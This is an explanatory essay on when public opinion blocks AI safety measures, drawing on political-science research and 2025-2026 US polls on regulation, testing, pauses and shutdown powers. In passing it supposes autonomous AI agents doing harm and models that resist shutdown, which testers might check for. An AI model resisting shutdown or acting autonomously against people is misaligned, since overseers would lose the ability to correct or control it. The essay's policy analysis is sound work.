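# Public opinion as a limit on AI safety measures, and how psychology can forecast public reactions to AI

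## What would it mean for public opinion to be the bottleneck?

AI safety measures are laws, agreements and company practices that aim to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Possible harms include people using AI to build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and humans losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Safety measures affect people who use AI, work alongside it and vote, so public opinion can help or defeat them. Pollsters and political scientists measure what people think of AI and rules for it. Psychologists also try to forecast how people will react to future AI developments.

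Six kinds of measure come up repeatedly in this debate:

- independent testing, in which someone other than the developer checks a model for dangerous abilities
- licensing, which obliges a company to get a government permit before it trains or releases the most powerful models
- a slowdown or pause in building more powerful systems
- shutdown powers, meaning the legal and technical ability to switch a system off
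- limits on products, such as a minimum age for chatbots that act as companions
- international agreements, in which states commit each other to any of the above

Public approval alone isn't enough for any of these measures. Independent testing also requires people who know how to test, officials willing to write and enforce the rule, and companies that comply. The public then has to accept the result, or at least tolerate it. A bottleneck is the one condition whose absence stops a measure when every other condition holds, so public opinion is the bottleneck only where a testing method exists and officials and companies are ready to do their part.

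That definition excludes many obstacles to AI safety measures. If no state can check whether its rivals have stopped training large models, a treaty on a pause lacks a workable method, and 90% support in the polls will not provide one. If officials oppose a law because they think it is bad policy, an angry public might still sway them, so public opinion is a useful way to influence them, but the bottleneck is their unwillingness. One way to test a case is to ask whether the measure would go through if public opinion changed and nothing else did.

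Outside referendums and boycotts, the public rarely acts on a measure directly. It acts through officials who fear losing votes and companies that fear losing customers. So "willing officials" has to mean officials who favour a measure on its merits, before they consider how voters will react. Otherwise every law blocked by its unpopularity would count as a failure of official will, and public opinion could never be the bottleneck.

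*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, makes a similar distinction. It separates developments that make restraint technically harder or more expensive, even when politicians agree it is needed, from developments that make restraint politically hard to attempt. The two overlap, since a more expensive measure is usually harder to win support for.

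### Where the question came from

In *A Research Agenda for Psychology and AI*, Allen (2024) asked in which areas public opinion is "likely to be the bottleneck to greater AI safety". Carter Allen wrote the agenda a few months before starting a doctorate, as a four-week project for an AI alignment course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. It was a runner-up for the course's AI strategy prize, and Allen posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 June 2024. Allen's premise was that very few people had thought rigorously about what psychology could contribute to the course of AI or to humanity's response. Allen listed anticipating society's reactions first among the possible contributions, ahead of better forecasting methods and research on human values.

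Most of the projects that Allen listed under society's response concern whether people will come to believe that AI systems are conscious. They include studying how easily a chatbot could persuade people of this, whether disagreement could grow into large-scale conflict, and how much extra consumers would pay for a model that suffered less. Allen also proposes studying whether people would notice a sudden acceleration in AI progress, and suggests the arrival of chatbots as a case study because people got used to them so fast. None of these projects would test whether the public would block a particular safety law. The closest proposals, elsewhere in the agenda, are to compare how opinion on AI has changed in different countries and to find out how easily people's beliefs about AI risk change.

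Allen acknowledged writing the agenda without thoroughly checking which projects other researchers had already done or thinking much about which were the most valuable. Allen also expected that large topics were missing, and hoped to write a later version that drew on more of the existing research.

Allen's own experiments after that were on the consciousness projects. One, published in July 2024, tested whether an AI model could persuade 400 Americans to feel more moral concern for digital beings. The agenda had also suggested experiments on people's willingness to harm an AI, and Allen built one with the psychologist Lucius Caviola. *Moral Concern for AI* reports that 498 participants, offered small bonuses to make a chatbot act out suffering, did so in only 1.4 of 3 rounds on average. Allen also worked on *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the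 public. On an undated profile page, Allen reports spending about 80% of working time as a doctoral student at Berkeley on biases in forecasting and risk communication, and 20% on human-AI interaction.

The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, published its *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* in November 2024. The institute closed at the end of July 2025 and left its agendas for others to pick up. In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) argues for measuring attitudes early, while conceding that they will probably shift as the technology advances. Knowing whether 5% or 95% of people hold a view today is informative even if the number later changes, and repeated surveys show which opinions last. Caviola was writing about AI that seems to have feelings, but the same reasoning applies equally well to attitudes towards a licensing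 law.

### Four ways opinion can hold a measure back

Allen did not define "bottleneck", and the word can cover quite different situations. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to require a licence for training any model above a certain size. The regulator has working tests, most legislators think the bill is sound, and the big developers have said they will comply, but the bill still fails because of the public.

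The bill may fail because of open opposition. Most voters might dislike it, perhaps because they expect it to hand the market to a few large firms, and legislators who would have voted for it might then back down. General opposition to AI rules looks uncommon. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a cross-country study, found that citizens favour regulation and tend to put safety before innovation, though less strongly in China and India. But people who favour regulation in general may still oppose a particular bill. Opposition could also come from unexpected places. Caviola suggests that people who come to see AI systems as sentient might resist efforts to align those systems' values with human ones, because they see this as brainwashing.

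Low salience produces the same failure even when most people support a measure. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. Suppose 70% of voters tell a pollster they support the licensing bill, but hardly any would change their vote over it and nobody calls their representative. The legislature spends its time on housing and hospitals, and the session ends without the bill passing. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an online essay, argues that people already fear AI and that the bottleneck is low salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI had raised public interest in regulating it. It attributes this partly to people avoiding reminders of their own death, which makes human extinction a poor campaign theme. This was the situation in November 2025,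 but salience can change much faster than people's basic views.

Support can also collapse when a measure's drawbacks become visible. Voters might like the invented bill and care about it, then learn that licensing will delay a popular assistant by eight months, or hear from a rival campaign what the bill will do to jobs. Support might then drop from 70% to 40% in the weeks before the vote. *The Closing Window* gives a reason to expect more of this over time, since the visible drawbacks of restraint grow as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI. Job losses and misuse of AI could instead increase support for restraint. The paper suggests letting people keep using existing systems under any restraint regime, which in the invented bill would mean exempting models already on the market.

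Finally, the bill may fail because of misperceived support, which means that politicians, or the public itself, are wrong about what the public wants. Suppose voters back the licensing bill, care about it and would accept the trade-offs. Legislators think otherwise, perhaps because the only people who write to them are angry about the bill, so they drop it. Supporters can make the same mistake about each other and keep quiet because each assumes that most people disagree. The obstacle is then a false belief about public opinion rather than public opinion itself, and accurate information could remove it without changing any voter's view of the bill.

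A gap between polls and laws does not necessarily mean that politicians misperceive public opinion. The Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians*, an advocacy piece, notes that American polls showed majorities for marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance years before politicians began turning them into legislation, and argues that the same is happening with AI safety. Misperception could cause such a delay, but so could low salience, or officials who know what voters want and have their own reasons for refusing. In that last case, public opinion is not the bottleneck.

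The diagnosis matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. A loud campaign makes sense if the public pays little attention to the issue. But if support is shallow, the same campaign may provoke opponents into spelling out the bill's drawbacks and reduce its chances of passing.

### How to read a poll about AI

A poll showing 70% support for the licensing bill rules out only one of these failures, open opposition. Learning more requires looking at how the pollster got the number. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, is a useful example.

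The AI Policy Institute used opt-in online panels, which consist of people who signed up to take surveys. In a random sample, by contrast, the pollster selects people by chance, so that everyone in the population has a known probability of selection. Opt-in panels are cheap and quick, but people who volunteer for online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than the general population, which could skew the results of a poll about AI.

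Pollsters try to correct such differences by weighting, or counting some answers more than others. If young people make up 10% of the respondents but 20% of voters, each young respondent's answer gets about double weight. The institute weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Weighting doesn't directly correct for traits that aren't on this list, such as how much someone uses chatbots.

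The margin of error describes how far a result might stray from the truth through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample the usual formula, at the 95% confidence level, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters normally quote that case. With 1,007 respondents, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007) ≈ 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of them would give an estimate within 3.1 points of the true figure.

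The institute reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points, which is larger than the formula gives for the full sample, probably because of weighting. When some answers count for much more than others, a sample carries less information than its size suggests. By the same formula, ±4.2 is the margin for about 544 equally weighted people. The formula also assumes random selection, so for an opt-in panel even the larger margin holds only if the weighting has corrected for the ways volunteers differ from other people.

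Margins of error are also wider for smaller groups. The survey included about 339 Republicans, and with the same allowance for weighting, their results have a margin of roughly ±7 points. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible" because the parties are two to six points apart on its main safety questions. That may be right, but a sample this size cannot reliably distinguish a gap of five points from no gap, or from a gap of ten.

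Question wording can change a survey result much more than sampling error does. The survey asked people to choose between a ban on local data centres and a stated alternative. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When it was a data centre with safety requirements and other safeguards, 38% did, although the ban was worded identically. Questions that instead ask people to agree or disagree with a single statement tend to overstate support for it, because some respondents agree with most statements they are given. The survey's highest figure, 86% for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, came from an agree-or-disagree question that mentioned no downside and no mechanism. The institute lists several possible mechanisms, from controls on specialised chips to cutting a data centre's power, and people who agree with the statement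 could still disagree about all of them.

Approval questions also don't measure salience. Pollsters can measure it by asking people to name the most important issues facing the country, without suggesting any, and counting how many mention AI. In this survey, 74% said AI will become a more important political issue than it is today, but that is a prediction about politics and only weak evidence of the respondents' own priorities.

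The last thing to check is who paid for a poll and what they chose to emphasise, since the sponsor picks the questions, the objections presented with them and the headline. The AI Policy Institute attached counter-arguments to most of its policy questions, published the full wording and acknowledged on its summary page that the size of the majority "depends on the question". Even so, the heading of one of its charts says that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. The chart shows eight measures, but elsewhere in the same document Republican support is 61% for government-led safety standards and 49% for coordinating standards with allied countries.

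## When does public opinion decide policy?

Even when a sound poll finds that most people want an AI safety measure, they may not get it. Political scientists have spent decades studying how often majorities get what they want, mostly in the United States, and their answers range from "usually" to "hardly ever". They disagree in large part because they count different policies and measure different people's opinions.

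### How often policy follows opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) looked at survey questions that American pollsters had repeated between 1935 and 1979. They identified 357 cases in which opinion had clearly shifted and checked whether policy had changed too. In about a third of the cases, it hadn't. When policy did change, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Policy matched opinion most often when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient.

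According to Wikisum's *Page and Shapiro*, a set of anonymous student notes, an issue counted as more salient when fewer people answered "don't know", which is a weak measure of how much people cared about it.

Large shifts in opinion are also rare. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) found that opinion moved by less than six percentage points on 58% of 1,128 repeated questions. Of the 556 significant changes they found, only 13% were 20 points or more.

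The same paper links very large changes in opinion to what experts and commentators say in the news, which makes it harder to tell who is leading whom. Suppose a president and some well-known scientists campaign for an AI testing law, opinion moves their way, and the law passes. In a count of cases where policy and opinion changed in the same direction, this law would look like evidence of public influence, even though the president wanted it all along. Page and Shapiro concluded in their 1983 study that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but that doesn't rule out leaders shaping opinion by campaigning before a law exists.

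Paul Burstein (2003), in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, pooled the published research and found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests. The effect was stronger on salient issues, and it remained when researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites. Burstein doubted how far these results generalise, because researchers mostly study issues for which polls exist, and pollsters mostly ask about things already in the news.

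*Democracy's Denominator* instead covers hundreds of issues on the US national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000. Public opinion on them had little or no relationship with what the government did. An AI bill that gets heavy news coverage is probably like the issues in Burstein's review, while a technical standard for testing models probably has more in common with the rest of the agenda.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support in each US state for 39 policies on subjects such as abortion, health care and education. States with higher support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but state policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

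Those two findings are compatible. Suppose states adopt a measure only once support for it passes 65%. Policy then responds to opinion, because the states with the law are the ones where it is most popular. But every state where support is between 50% and 65% lacks a law that its majority wants. Lax and Phillips found that the gap between policy and majority opinion was smaller on salient issues and in states with more professional legislatures. Support of 60% in a poll may therefore improve an AI safety measure's chances and still leave it well short of passing.

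### Whose opinion counts

Average citizens often want the same policies as richer citizens, so a law may match majority opinion even if the majority had no influence on it. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tried to separate the influence of the two groups. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes covered by national surveys between 1981 and 2002 and recorded whether each took effect within four years. For each change, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, where households earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also counted how many powerful interest groups favored or opposed it.

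Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when tested separately. On a common scale, the coefficients were 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for affluent citizens and 0.59 for interest groups. When all three were in one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for affluent citizens and interest groups barely changed, at 0.76 and 0.56.

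In Gilens and Page's model, a policy change has an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favour it and a 45% chance if four in five do. If support among average citizens varies by the same amount and the model's other variables are held constant, the chance stays at around 30%. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans have little or no independent influence on policy, and several newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

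Bashir (2015) disputed both Gilens and Page's statistics and the way people interpret them. The preferences of average and affluent citizens are highly correlated (r = 0.78, even after Gilens and Page's corrections), so researchers have few cases for distinguishing one group's influence from the other's. To see how much this mattered, Bashir generated artificial data in which average citizens had real influence (a true coefficient of about 0.4) and ran the same kind of regression on it. In more than 20% of the trials, the regression estimated their influence as essentially zero. A near-zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that average citizens' true influence is near zero.

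Bashir also found 185 cases in the original data in which the average and affluent groups were on opposite sides. Average citizens got the outcome they wanted in 47% of them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they generally lose, but it doesn't prove that they had influence, since they could have won for other reasons. For example, average citizens more often wanted to leave things as they were in these cases, which is the usual outcome.

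Even with all three groups included, the model also explains only about 7% of the variation in which changes happened. Gilens and Page think better measures of wealthy people and interest groups would raise that figure, but acknowledge that much of policymaking may be idiosyncratic.

The dispute over the influence of rich and average voters matters for AI safety only where the two groups want different things. If both want independent testing, the finding about interest groups matters more, and Bashir's simulation largely does not challenge it. Interest groups' positions had almost no correlation with what average citizens wanted (0.04), and business groups' positions had a slightly negative correlation.

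### Why business does better on obscure issues

In Gilens and Page's data, business groups had nearly twice the estimated effect of membership organisations such as unions, mostly because about twice as many business groups took part in a typical issue. One business group had roughly the same influence as one membership group. The disadvantage of a small AI safety organisation facing a dozen company lobbyists may therefore come from being outnumbered rather than from inherent weakness.

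Gilens and Page could study only policies that national pollsters had asked about, so their data leave out most obscure ones. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had suggested decades earlier that business tends to beat ordinary citizens when few people are following the issue. Pepper Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, developed this idea by comparing fights over corporate takeovers and executive pay in Europe and Japan.

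Corporate takeover rules are technical, and voters rarely follow them. Culpepper found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Politicians and journalists deferred to managers' expertise, and much of the work on the rules happened in small committees where business was well represented. But once executive pay made voters angry, politicians had a reason to learn about the subject and act against managers' wishes, and managers' expertise and private access counted for less. On Culpepper's account, business power depends heavily on an issue's salience to voters. How much AI matters in the 2026 elections may therefore be a better guide to a safety law's prospects than the size of the majority that supports it.

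A single AI law can involve both kinds of politics. Voters may follow a debate about whether companies must test their most powerful models. Far fewer will follow the decisions about which models the rule covers, who qualifies as an independent tester, or what happens when a model fails. A public campaign could get the law passed and still lose most of what it wanted when the regulations are written.

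### The public as a thermostat

A new law can also change the opinion that produced it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to the device on the wall, which calls for heat only while the room is colder than its setting. The model is:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, and P is the level it has. R, the public's relative preference, is how much more policy it wants than it has. Survey questions about whether the government is doing too little or too much measure R, so the answers depend partly on what the government is already doing. R can fall because people want less regulation than before, or because they have received some of the regulation they wanted.

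In an example of the second case, 100 voters each prefer a level of AI regulation from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete ban). Ten want a 1, 15 want a 2, 20 want a 4, 25 want a 6 and 30 want an 8. The median voter, the one in the middle, wants a 6. Regulation starts at 2, and the legislature then passes two laws.

| Level of regulation (P) | "Too little" | "About right" | "Too much" | R for the median voter |
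|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (today) | 75 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 (after a testing law) | 55 | 20 | 25 | 2 |
| 6 (after a licensing law) | 30 | 25 | 45 | 0 |

Support for more regulation drops by 20 points after the testing law and falls to 30% after the licensing law, which gives the median voter exactly the level of regulation they wanted. A newspaper could report either drop as a backlash, even though nobody in this example has changed their mind.

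Asking about repeal would help tell the difference. Once the testing law passed, only the 25 voters who wanted a 1 or a 2 would want it repealed. The other 75 would keep the law, including 20 who no longer want anything stricter.

Wlezien tested the model on US federal spending. Nearly every year, surveys had asked Americans whether the country spent too much, too little or about the right amount on areas such as defence, health and welfare. Subtracting the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little" gives net support for more spending. No survey measured P* directly, so for defence Wlezien used changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union as a proxy.

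Between 1977 and 1991, net support for more defence spending was about 2.7 points lower for each 1% increase in defence funding, after inflation. This estimate rests on only 15 annual observations, but it was still 2.5 points when Wlezien excluded 1981 and 1982, the years with the largest increases.

People reacted less to social spending than to defence. They mostly didn't react to the budgets of particular programmes, though welfare was a partial exception. They did react to social spending as a whole, but only by about 0.18 points for each 1%. Wlezien's explanation is that people hear much less about these budgets than about defence, so they are less likely to notice changes and react to them.

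New AI rules may or may not reduce public demand for more regulation. A well-known law might satisfy some of that demand, as higher defence budgets did, but an obscure standard might have no effect, and voters would keep asking for rules that partly exist. The preferred level of regulation can also change. Dislike of the Soviet Union made Americans want more defence, and a frightening AI system could make them want more regulation. R might then stay high even while governments pass laws.

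*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a September 2023 survey in which 60% of British respondents said their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% said it was doing too much. By Wlezien's measure, that is net support of 57 points. This figure shows that people wanted more regulation than they thought they had, but not how much more. A lower figure today would not by itself mean that the public wanted less regulation than in 2023.

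### When politicians and voters misjudge support

Officials can respond to public opinion only as they perceive it. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate support for various policies in their districts, then compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative positions, and Republicans overestimated it more than Democrats did.

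One possible cause is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican legislators, in the years before the surveys. A politician who judges a district by its letters and phone calls would then misjudge public opinion there, like the legislators who dropped the invented licensing bill.

Voters also misjudge each other's views. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality*, surveyed 6,119 Americans about major climate policies. Between 66% and 80% supported them, depending on the policy, but respondents guessed, on average, that only 37% to 43% of Americans did.

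Dreksler and colleagues' review draws on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies of opinion on AI, but it reports what people themselves think, not what they or their politicians believe others think. It therefore can't show whether the same gap between actual and perceived support exists for AI. Finding out would also require asking legislators or the public to estimate how many people back a specific measure, such as compulsory testing.

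It is also uncertain whether politicians who misjudge public support for AI safety measures would overestimate or underestimate it. The errors that Broockman and Skovron found followed party lines, but support for these measures may not. Some politicians might overestimate how much their voters want AI rules, especially if they have just seen an advocacy group's poll.

### Is opinion better at stopping things than at starting them?

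*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues that public opinion is "better at stopping rather than starting", and that hostility to AI therefore favours caution. Its examples include Donald Trump's failure to repeal Obamacare in his first term, the defeat of the Keystone XL oil pipeline extension, and the many building projects that neighbours have blocked.

In US studies, majorities that wanted to keep things as they were got their way much more often than majorities that wanted change. In the cases Gilens and Page studied, a change happened about 30% of the time when a narrow majority favoured it, and only 43% of the time when 80% of the public did. According to the Sentience Institute's summary of Alan Monroe's work, the US government kept the status quo in 70% of the cases between 1980 and 1993 where the public preferred it.

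But most proposed changes fail whatever the public thinks. Only 588 of the 1,779 in Gilens and Page's data (33%) were adopted. Bashir reports that when neither average nor affluent citizens favoured a change, it was still adopted 23% of the time. The adoption rate is therefore about ten points below the overall figure with public opposition, and about ten points above it with 80% support. This comparison is rough, since it sets ordinary opposition against overwhelming support, and neither figure shows what caused the outcome. Still, it gives little reason to think that opinion itself is better at blocking changes than at bringing them about.

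The asymmetry comes largely from the political system. An American bill has to get through two chambers and past a president, among other obstacles, and can fail at any of them. Even changes with strong support from both affluent citizens and interest groups happened only about 56% of the time. This gives an advantage to anyone who opposes a change, whether a company fighting a safety law or an angry public. Interest groups already use this advantage. On issues where at least one group took a side, most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%.

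Whether this favours caution depends on what happens if nobody acts. Where a company may train and release a model without asking anyone, development continues by default, and supporters of a licence requirement or a pause have the harder job of securing a change. The public can get its way more easily when AI developers need something new, such as planning permission for a data centre, a subsidy, or a national law that overrides stricter local ones. The pipeline and the building projects are cases of this second kind, so they provide little evidence about whether public hostility could produce a licensing law.

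The essay does mention bans on facial recognition in San Francisco and Boston, which are new laws and so examples of starting a policy. It also describes how public hostility may lead a company to spend more on safety without a new law, if the company expects trouble from a state attorney general or an ambitious city councillor. The essay concedes that the company might spend the money on public relations instead, and that anti-AI feeling could backfire, for example through badly designed regulation.

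Direct votes bypass the politicians who might otherwise let a popular measure die. Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) describes research that compared polls with the results of state ballot initiatives. The two correlated strongly, and the polls were not biased towards liberals or conservatives overall. The size of the error seemed to depend on how the poll question was framed and how the initiative would change the status quo. A poll on an AI measure is therefore probably a better guide to whether it would pass in a referendum than in a legislature, although a poll about changing the law may still mislead.

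Patience alone is a poor strategy for passing legislation. The Center for AI Policy urges campaigners to remain steadfast, but Gilens and Page tracked whether each proposed policy change was adopted within four years, and most of those adopted came within the first two. A majority that has already waited three years for an AI law can't assume that waiting longer will make one more likely.

Once a safety law passes, the advantage of the status quo, which previously worked against it, protects it, because repeal is now the change. Wlezien's model suggests a further obstacle to repeal. In the worked example, if the legislature repealed the testing law, the share of voters saying there was too little regulation would rise from 55% back to 75%, provided they noticed the repeal.

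## Which AI safety measures does the public say it supports?

Most Americans support nearly every AI safety measure that pollsters asked about in late 2025 and 2026, but the majorities range from 51% to 86%. Support varies partly because the measures differ and partly because pollsters asked about them in different ways.

Two of the best polls use panels whose members were recruited at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives complete results from two rounds of interviews, mostly with the same people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a joint venture of the Associated Press news agency and the research organisation NORC. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) covers a larger survey by the University of Southern California (USC), run for a podcast series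 on AI, data centres and trust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, when warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news, so respondents may have been more worried than usual.

News organisations sponsored two of the other polls. YouGov (2026) ran one for *The Economist*, and a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran the other for Fox News (2026).

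Some poll sponsors have a stake in the answers. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) comes from an organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging. The table gives shortened versions of the questions.

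| Question | Pollster or sponsor | Date and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026; 1,320 adults | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | USC, reported by Millman | October 2026; 2,980 adults | 76% too little |
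| Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | Navigator Research | October 2026; national survey | 66% more, 12% less |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; adults | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Should the US coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently? | Fox News | 15–18 May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently |
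| Should states be able to regulate AI? | AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | 70% want states to keep some authority, 16% would bar them |
| Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Is AI advancing too quickly? | YouGov for *The Economist* | 29 May–1 June 2026; national poll | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
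| Which of four options is closest to what US AI companies should do? | Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; adults | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Should there be an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | 64% yes |

### More regulation in general

Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of Americans want more AI regulation than they have, and polls differ partly because they offer different answers. In Annenberg's first round, in February and March 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little and 26% thought it had done about the right amount. The Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 March 2026 asked a yes-or-no question, which gave people with mild views no middle answer. In that poll, 74% said the government wasn't doing enough and only 13% said it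 was.

USC's 76% is harder to explain because its question closely resembles Annenberg's, yet the result is eight points above Annenberg's summer figure. USC polled about three months later, so opinion may have changed. USC's survey also asked about data centres and trust in big technology companies, and if those questions came first, they could have made people more likely to favour rules.

Pollsters that repeat their own questions find demand for regulation rising slowly. Navigator Research recorded a rise of six points between December 2025 and October 2026, and Quinnipiac's 74% was up from 69% in April 2025. Annenberg's increase between its two rounds was only 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2, so opinion there may not have changed at all. By Wlezien's measure, net support in Annenberg's summer round was about 60 points, which means Americans still wanted more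 regulation than they had noticed by then.

People can want regulation without disliking AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The year before, the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%. The majority that supports regulation is clearly larger than the group that is more concerned than excited. In its spring results, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country thought the government had done too little. So did 57% of those who expected equally good and bad effects, and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. The last group made up only about 7% of the sample, so its figure is rough.

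All these results come from the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* and the 2023 British survey also found a general preference for regulation abroad, but that doesn't show that a rule with 86% support in the United States would get 86% elsewhere.

### Particular safety rules

Americans support some specific safety rules more than they support regulation in general. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% said companies should meet independent standards, while 66% in a Navigator poll wanted more regulation. Quinnipiac's respondents backed the standards after hearing that development might slow, though they weren't told by how much or who would lose out.

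The format probably explains part of the 20-point difference. Someone who thinks there is about the right amount of regulation can still support safety standards, perhaps believing that companies already have to meet them. "Independent" and "safety" are also attractive words, while "regulation" puts some people off.

Agreement was even higher in a Quinnipiac poll, where 91% said it is important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI, including 74% who called it very important. This result is of little use for choosing between measures, because a guardrail could be a company's internal policy, a testing law or a ban.

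A 2025 Gallup poll found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents favoured maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, but Gallup didn't ask which rules. In the same poll, 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many respondents must have wanted both, and their answers about rules don't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

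Support for human control of AI is also broad. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, reports that about eight in ten respondents call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Like those who agreed with an off switch in the AI Policy Institute's survey, these respondents supported a goal, and a legal shutdown power is only one way to pursue it.

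People also have several dangers in mind when they ask for safety rules. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Still, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Independent testing could cover both dangers, since a tester can check whether a model helps with weapons and whether it resists shutdown. A shutdown power mainly addresses harm by autonomous agents, so a campaign for it that focuses only on runaway AI may miss most people's bigger worry.

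Many people worry about how AI will affect everyday life. In 2026, Annenberg asked people what effect AI would have in 13 areas over ten years. They were most negative about personal privacy, where 69% expected harm, and children's safety online, where 61% did. Medical research was the only area where more people expected benefit than harm, by 57% to 16%. Annenberg didn't ask about limits on AI products for children, but these fears suggest that such limits would initially be popular.

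None of the questions in the table is about a licence to train or release a model. In the closest result, from a Future of Life Institute survey, about three-quarters of respondents wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before release. A drug company needs official approval before it can sell a new medicine, so the comparison implies something like a licence for release. It doesn't cover permission to train a model, and respondents may have been thinking more about the testing than the approval.

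International agreements have the weakest support, at least when described in general terms. In a Fox News poll, only 51% of voters said the United States should coordinate with other countries, while 49% said it should act independently. But the University of Maryland (2025) found that majorities in both parties favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Maryland question named a particular weapon to ban, while the Fox News question asked voters to choose between international cooperation in general and national independence, which is an old partisan argument. A treaty on advanced AI could get more than 51% support if people knew what it would forbid, or less once its opponents presented it as a loss of independence.

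### Slowing down and stopping

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC found 64% and YouGov found 65%, in polls nearly four months apart. TechRadar reported 71% from another YouGov poll in May 2026. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, from early 2026, reports that about 60% of registered voters said the same, though that poll asked about the use of AI rather than its development. Only 1% to 8% of respondents in the AP-NORC, Fox News and June YouGov polls called the pace too slow.

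Quinnipiac asked what companies should do about AI development. This is more informative than asking whether AI is moving too fast, because a person can think so without wanting anyone to intervene. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted companies to stop (30%) or slow down (47%), and the remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion. At about the same time, 64% told AP-NORC that development was too fast. The two questions don't measure quite the same thing, because someone may believe that the pace has been about right so far, as 27% did in the AP-NORC poll, and still want companies to slow down from here.

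Most people who want to restrain AI development don't want to halt it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, as Quinnipiac's figures also suggest.

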